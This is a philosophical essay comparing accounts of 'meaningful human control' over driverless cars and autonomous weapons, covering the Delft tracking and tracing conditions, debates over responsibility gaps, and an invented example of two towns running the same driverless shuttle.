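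Tracking is easier for automated driving than for weapons, because most traffic rules concern things a sensor can register, such as a red light or a solid line. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. A weapon would even have to distinguish ordinary civilians from those who seem to be taking part in armed resistance. Physical features may not show whether something is hostile. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a British naval defence system in the Falklands War, which they say classified an incoming Argentine Exocet missile as friendly because allies used that type. Enemies may also tamper with a weapon or try to mislead it, which other road users seldom do to a car.

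Because driving is continuous, nobody can approve each movement of the steering wheel the way a commander can decide on a single attack. A rule requiring a human decision before every dangerous act would forbid automated driving or reduce it to constant supervision, which people do badly.

Continuous driving also produces far more evidence than military attacks do, which matters because tracking requires people to be able to verify how a system responds. As a rule of thumb, if a system has had no failures in N comparable trials, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/N. To show with that confidence that a car misses fewer than one in 1,000 crossing vehicles, its makers would need it to detect about 3,000 in a row. A large fleet could encounter that many quickly, but an army may never carry out 3,000 comparable attacks, and its enemy would change tactics in the meantime.

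Some, including the Holy See, object that machines should never decide to kill, however accurate they are. The closest case in traffic is a hypothetical one that has attracted much public attention, in which a crash is unavoidable and the software has to select whom to hit. Even there, the aim is not to kill anyone. The Delft account starts from compatibilism and doesn't directly answer this objection to weapons, but an answer is much less necessary for traffic.

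### Asaro, Roorda and control from a distance

Writers on weapons had already disagreed about how close the responsible person must be to an attack. The philosopher Peter Asaro and the lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell hold that a human operator must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Mark Roorda replied in 2016 that NATO's existing procedures for selecting targets can be enough, even if no operator is involved when the weapon strikes.

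Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reconstruct Roorda's argument as two cases. If commanders follow the procedures, they use the weapon only where it will behave as they intend. If they use it anywhere else, its behaviour traces back to their culpable decision. In both cases, somebody is in control and there is no gap.

This leaves out a third case, in which a commander follows the procedure, reasonably believes that the weapon suits the situation, and is wrong. The weapon then does something the commander did not intend, but the commander is not culpable for deciding to use it. A driver can be in the same position after checking that the road and the weather meet the conditions in the manual, without knowing that the car cannot detect crossing trucks.

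The Delft authors agree with Roorda that a person can control an outcome without being near it in space or time or being its immediate cause, and that social and legal rules help to make people responsible. But they argue that current rules are insufficient, since commanders may follow them without understanding the weapon. They also worry that people who depend on computers for their decisions may feel less responsible for the results, and that the military advantage of speed may lower the amount of human judgement that armed forces consider acceptable.

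Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Asaro about present-day machines, though for a different reason. A robot that could start an attack by itself in an unstructured environment would not be under meaningful human control, because current robots cannot respond to the reasons that the law of armed conflict requires. Their conclusion depends on current technology, whereas Asaro's requirement would still apply if the robots improved.

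The Delft account can be applied to driverless cars because it allows for control at a distance. On Asaro's view of weapons, control requires someone to decide at about the time of the harmful act, and a driverless taxi has no such person. On the Delft view, the decision can come earlier, when somebody approves the software or limits the roads it may run on. The Delft philosophers' doubt about commanders also applies to drivers of level 2 cars, many of whom do not watch the road as the manual requires.

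### Weapons that the driving version would allow

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car which cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control on a road that keeps cyclists out. The same reasoning applies to weapons. Suppose a navy closes a stretch of open sea, patrols its edges so that no civilian ship can enter, and leaves a thoroughly tested device there that finds and sinks enemy submarines without anyone approving each attack. An officer who knows the device's limits decides where to put it and accepts that she will answer for what it sinks.

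The device appears to satisfy both conditions of the Delft account, but it fails on Asaro's account. It is also an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, the kind many campaigners want to ban. The Delft authors accept this kind of result. They say that future weapons with a high level of autonomy could remain under meaningful human control if technology and institutions improve and armed forces use the weapons only in suitable operations.

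Whether the device would pass a campaigner's test depends on details that the Delft conditions leave out. According to Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare*, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes list reliable technology, accurate information for users and the opportunity for timely human intervention among the essentials. If the officer cannot call the device off after a ceasefire, it fails the last of these. The Delft conditions do not separately require timely intervention, although a device that goes on attacking after its navy wants it to stop would no longer be tracking the relevant reasons.

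A defender can reply that meaningful human control is necessary for a weapon to be acceptable but not sufficient. That is a good reply in philosophy but a weaker one in politics, where campaigners use the phrase to define what a treaty should forbid. In 2015, more than 1,000 researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". A treaty that combined that wording with the Delft definition would not cover the submarine hunter or the weapon in the commander's unlawful attack, although the attack itself would remain a crime.

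Campaigners therefore have reason to prefer rules about specific features of control. *Uncertainty and Meaningful Human Control* (2021) contrasts such rules with general criteria that any arrangement of people and weapons must meet. The Delft conditions are general criteria. As an example of the stricter approach, the paper quotes a default rule from Amoroso and Tamburrini, which would require every weapon to operate at one of the two lowest levels of autonomy unless the international community had put it on an agreed list of exceptions.

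Traffic law already resembles this rule more than it resembles the Delft conditions, since the Vienna Convention requires a driver and treats automated systems as an exception. But a road authority can test a car and withdraw its approval, which no international body could easily do with a state's weapons. A permissive account of control does less damage in traffic because other rules keep many dangerous vehicles off the road.

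### One phrase, several meanings

The oldest complaint about meaningful human control is that its meaning is unclear. Horowitz and Scharre made it in 2015, and in 2019 Merel Ekelhof, who writes on the law of autonomous weapons, called for "Moving beyond semantics" in the title of an article. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, still find no universally accepted definition and note that the concept is not part of international humanitarian law. The United States has criticised the concept as subjective and ambiguous.

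Some of the vagueness was deliberate. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, treat the word "meaningful" mainly as a sign that states still have to define the concept together. They leave open how far away in time or distance a person can be and still have control. The vagueness helped negotiations because states could agree that humans must keep control before agreeing on how much. It is less useful to engineers, and the Delft conditions were an attempt to give them something more definite.

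Scott Robbins, whose analysis Liu and Xu summarise, examines each word of "meaningful human control". "Meaningful" may describe the control, the human, who has to be qualified for the task, or the things in life that people should keep deciding for themselves. The human may be a designer, an operator, a government or the person whom the machine affects. For example, a cyclist who makes eye contact with a driver to check that he has seen her has some control over her own safety. When the car drives itself, looking at the person in the front seat doesn't tell her whether the car has detected her.

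The Delft account does not cover the cyclist's loss of control over her own safety. A car can stop for her every time because lawmakers and engineers want it to, yet she cannot tell that it will, so she is safe only under other people's control. Designers could fix this with a signal on the outside of the car, but neither the tracking condition nor the tracing condition requires one.

Another complaint is that people who demand human control want it for different purposes, and each purpose puts the human in a different place:

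- For safety, the human belongs wherever they reduce accidents, which may be nowhere near the vehicle.
- For responsibility, somebody must understand the system and answer for it, but need not be there when harm occurs.
- For the dignity of a person whom a weapon may kill, a human has to make the last decision.
- For public consent, people who share the road with automated cars need a say in the rules.
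- For public trust, a person behind the wheel may reassure pedestrians without making the car any safer.

Dignity matters most in the weapons debate, where it supports Asaro's requirement. In driving, the main concerns are safety and responsibility, and the Delft researchers want one notion of control to serve both. This depends on a connection between better responsibility mechanisms and road safety, which Santoni de Sio and colleagues list among the topics that still need research. If the two purposes conflicted, the account would not determine which should take priority. For example, a town might have to choose between a safer shuttle that nobody fully understands and a more dangerous one whose engineer can explain every failure.

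### Gaps in control instead of gaps in responsibility

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, think that the whole debate has misidentified the problem. They define a responsibility gap as a situation in which an artificial agent has done something for which blame is fitting, although nobody can blame a human being for it. They argue that no such situation is possible:

1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it to someone.
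2. If there is a reason to do something, it must be possible to do it.
3. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to attribute it.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think so many people believe in responsibility gaps because they overlook two things. Harm can occur without anybody deserving blame, as when low sun blinds a careful driver. And when the person closest to the harm has an excuse, somebody further back may be to blame, such as an engineer whose negligence led a driverless car to crash. They also criticise Robert Sparrow for saying that a human who had done what an autonomous weapon did would face a war crimes charge. They reply that a machine that cannot respond to moral reasons is more like a small child, and that we do not see a responsibility gap when a small child does harm.

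Much of this agrees with the Delft account, whose tracing condition requires an assessor to look for the negligent engineer. The disagreement is about cases in which the search finds nobody, and here the argument depends on the definition. Andreas Matthias worried that people might not deserve blame for what learning machines do, which does not imply that blame is still fitting. Someone who holds only this weaker view can accept all three steps.

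Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could answer that the weaker view describes nothing bad, since an accident for which nobody deserves blame is just an accident. The Delft researchers can reply by pointing to the other kinds of responsibility. Even when everyone involved was careful, nobody may be able to explain a crash, and nobody may have had the job of preventing it. The argument against responsibility gaps does not address either problem.

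Veluwenkamp and Hindriks worry about a lack of control, which they also call a "control gap", though they use the term differently from the Delft group. They say an agent has a control gap when its actual control over what it causes falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. We can recognize a control gap by the unacceptable risk the agent poses to others. A drunk driver therefore has a control gap as soon as he sets off, even if he gets home safely, while a sober driver who crashes without negligence does not. The acceptable risk may be lower for machines than for people, because we forgive some human weaknesses that we need not build into a car.

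Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that designers, manufacturers, regulators and the governments that build roads all have a duty to close these gaps. Meaningful human control is one of four ways to do so, along with safety engineering, social control and making the machine a moral agent, though nobody can yet do the last.

This approach suits driving, where authorities already decide which risks are acceptable. It also handles the commander's unlawful attack more naturally. Her weapon exposes civilians to an unacceptable risk, so it has a control gap, and she is to blame for using it. The Delft account implies instead that the weapon is under meaningful human control. But under the new approach, people will dispute which risks are acceptable much as they dispute which reasons are relevant.

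It also asks for less than the Delft account. A car that rarely harmed anyone would have no control gap even if nobody understood why it drove so well. In practice, its makers would have to show that the risk was low, and somebody would learn a good deal about the car in the process. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* keeps part of the old idea by dividing it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The word "epistemic" suggests cases in which people cannot find out who is responsible.

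### Denying that there is a gap

Other philosophers think that AI creates no responsibility gap, or none that matters. In 2016, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller defended the use of some autonomous weapons, arguing that what matters most morally is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly rather than who is responsible for each death. Daniel Tigard argues that our practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to deal with new technology.

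Simpson and Müller's argument is at least as strong for cars. Societies already accept some road deaths for which nobody is to blame, as long as the roads and vehicles meet reasonable standards. If automated cars reduced deaths without shifting the danger onto pedestrians and cyclists, it is hard to see why a few more blameless accidents among those that remain should count against the cars.

Tigard's view gets some support from the courts, which found somebody to hold responsible after the crashes in Arizona and near Key Largo. But a court can do this only after somebody is hurt, and the Delft researchers also want people to take responsibility beforehand.

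Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reject both "deflationism", which denies the problem, and "fatalism", which treats it as new and unsolvable. Their case against deflationism is strongest for explanation and prevention. It is weaker for blame, where deflationists can fairly ask what we lose if nobody is at fault and the victims receive compensation.

One possible answer is that victims have nobody to resent. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* asks how victims can make sense of what happened to them. Philosophers call resentment, gratitude and similar responses "reactive attitudes". According to *Responsibility gaps and technology*, the dispute about responsibility gaps is partly an old one about how much these attitudes should matter in a theory of responsibility. When a driverless car kills someone and nobody is at fault, people who think these attitudes matter a great deal will see the lack of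 anyone to resent as a loss, while others will see a tragic accident. Neither the tracking nor the tracing condition can settle this, because the two sides disagree about what responsibility is for.

### Two shuttles

An invented example shows that a driverless car could be under nobody's control, even if engineers, managers and legislators can all have control.

Two towns run the same model of driverless shuttle with the same software. In each town it follows a fixed route in daylight at up to 25 km/h, and nobody steers it, either on board or remotely. Road authority inspectors tested it on both routes, varying one circumstance at a time, and found that it reliably stops for pedestrians, children, cyclists and crossing trucks.

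In the first town, the operator employs a safety manager who reads the test results and incident reports for every software version. She can take the shuttles off the road, and she knows she will have to answer for them if she doesn't. Since she clearly satisfies tracing, whether the shuttle is under meaningful human control depends on tracking. The shuttle meets that condition because it responds to the reasons that matter on that route. If the inspectors had found that it did not stop for people in wheelchairs, it would have failed despite the manager's understanding.

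In the second town, the operator leases its shuttles. The supplier treats the test results as a trade secret, and the inspectors may give the operator only a certificate. The supplier's engineers know the software's limits but not where the shuttles run. The operator's managers know that people will blame them for an accident, but they have no way of finding out what the shuttle cannot do.

The second shuttle drives exactly like the first, so it does equally well on tracking. But it fails on tracing, because nobody at the supplier can foresee the effects of using it on that route and nobody at the operator is in a position to understand it. It fails even the weaker 2018 wording of the tracing condition, which most cars satisfy easily.

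On the Delft account, more people can supply the reasons a car responds to than can answer for the car. Legislators' reasons count for tracking because the second shuttle follows the rules they made. But a member of parliament who voted for those rules doesn't meet the tracing condition, because they don't understand the shuttle and did not put it on the road.

The inspectors are a harder case. They understand the shuttle and must answer for approving it, but the 2018 wording limits tracing to people who help to design, program, operate or deploy a system, which seems to exclude them. The later Delft work, however, treats public institutions as part of the system. If inspectors count, the second shuttle meets the tracing condition, and so does any car that an authority has tested competently. A sensible test is whether the inspectors keep monitoring the vehicle after approving it. An inspector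 who receives every incident report and can withdraw the approval has much the same role as the first town's safety manager, unlike one who only signs a certificate.

The objection that the account is too permissive is therefore right about the weaker wording. The second shuttle fails that wording only because a contract keeps the necessary knowledge from the people who would have to answer for the shuttle. Many more cars could fail the stricter wording. The later shift to degrees of control makes the account more permissive again, because the second shuttle would receive a low score and the town could keep running it unless an authority had set a minimum.
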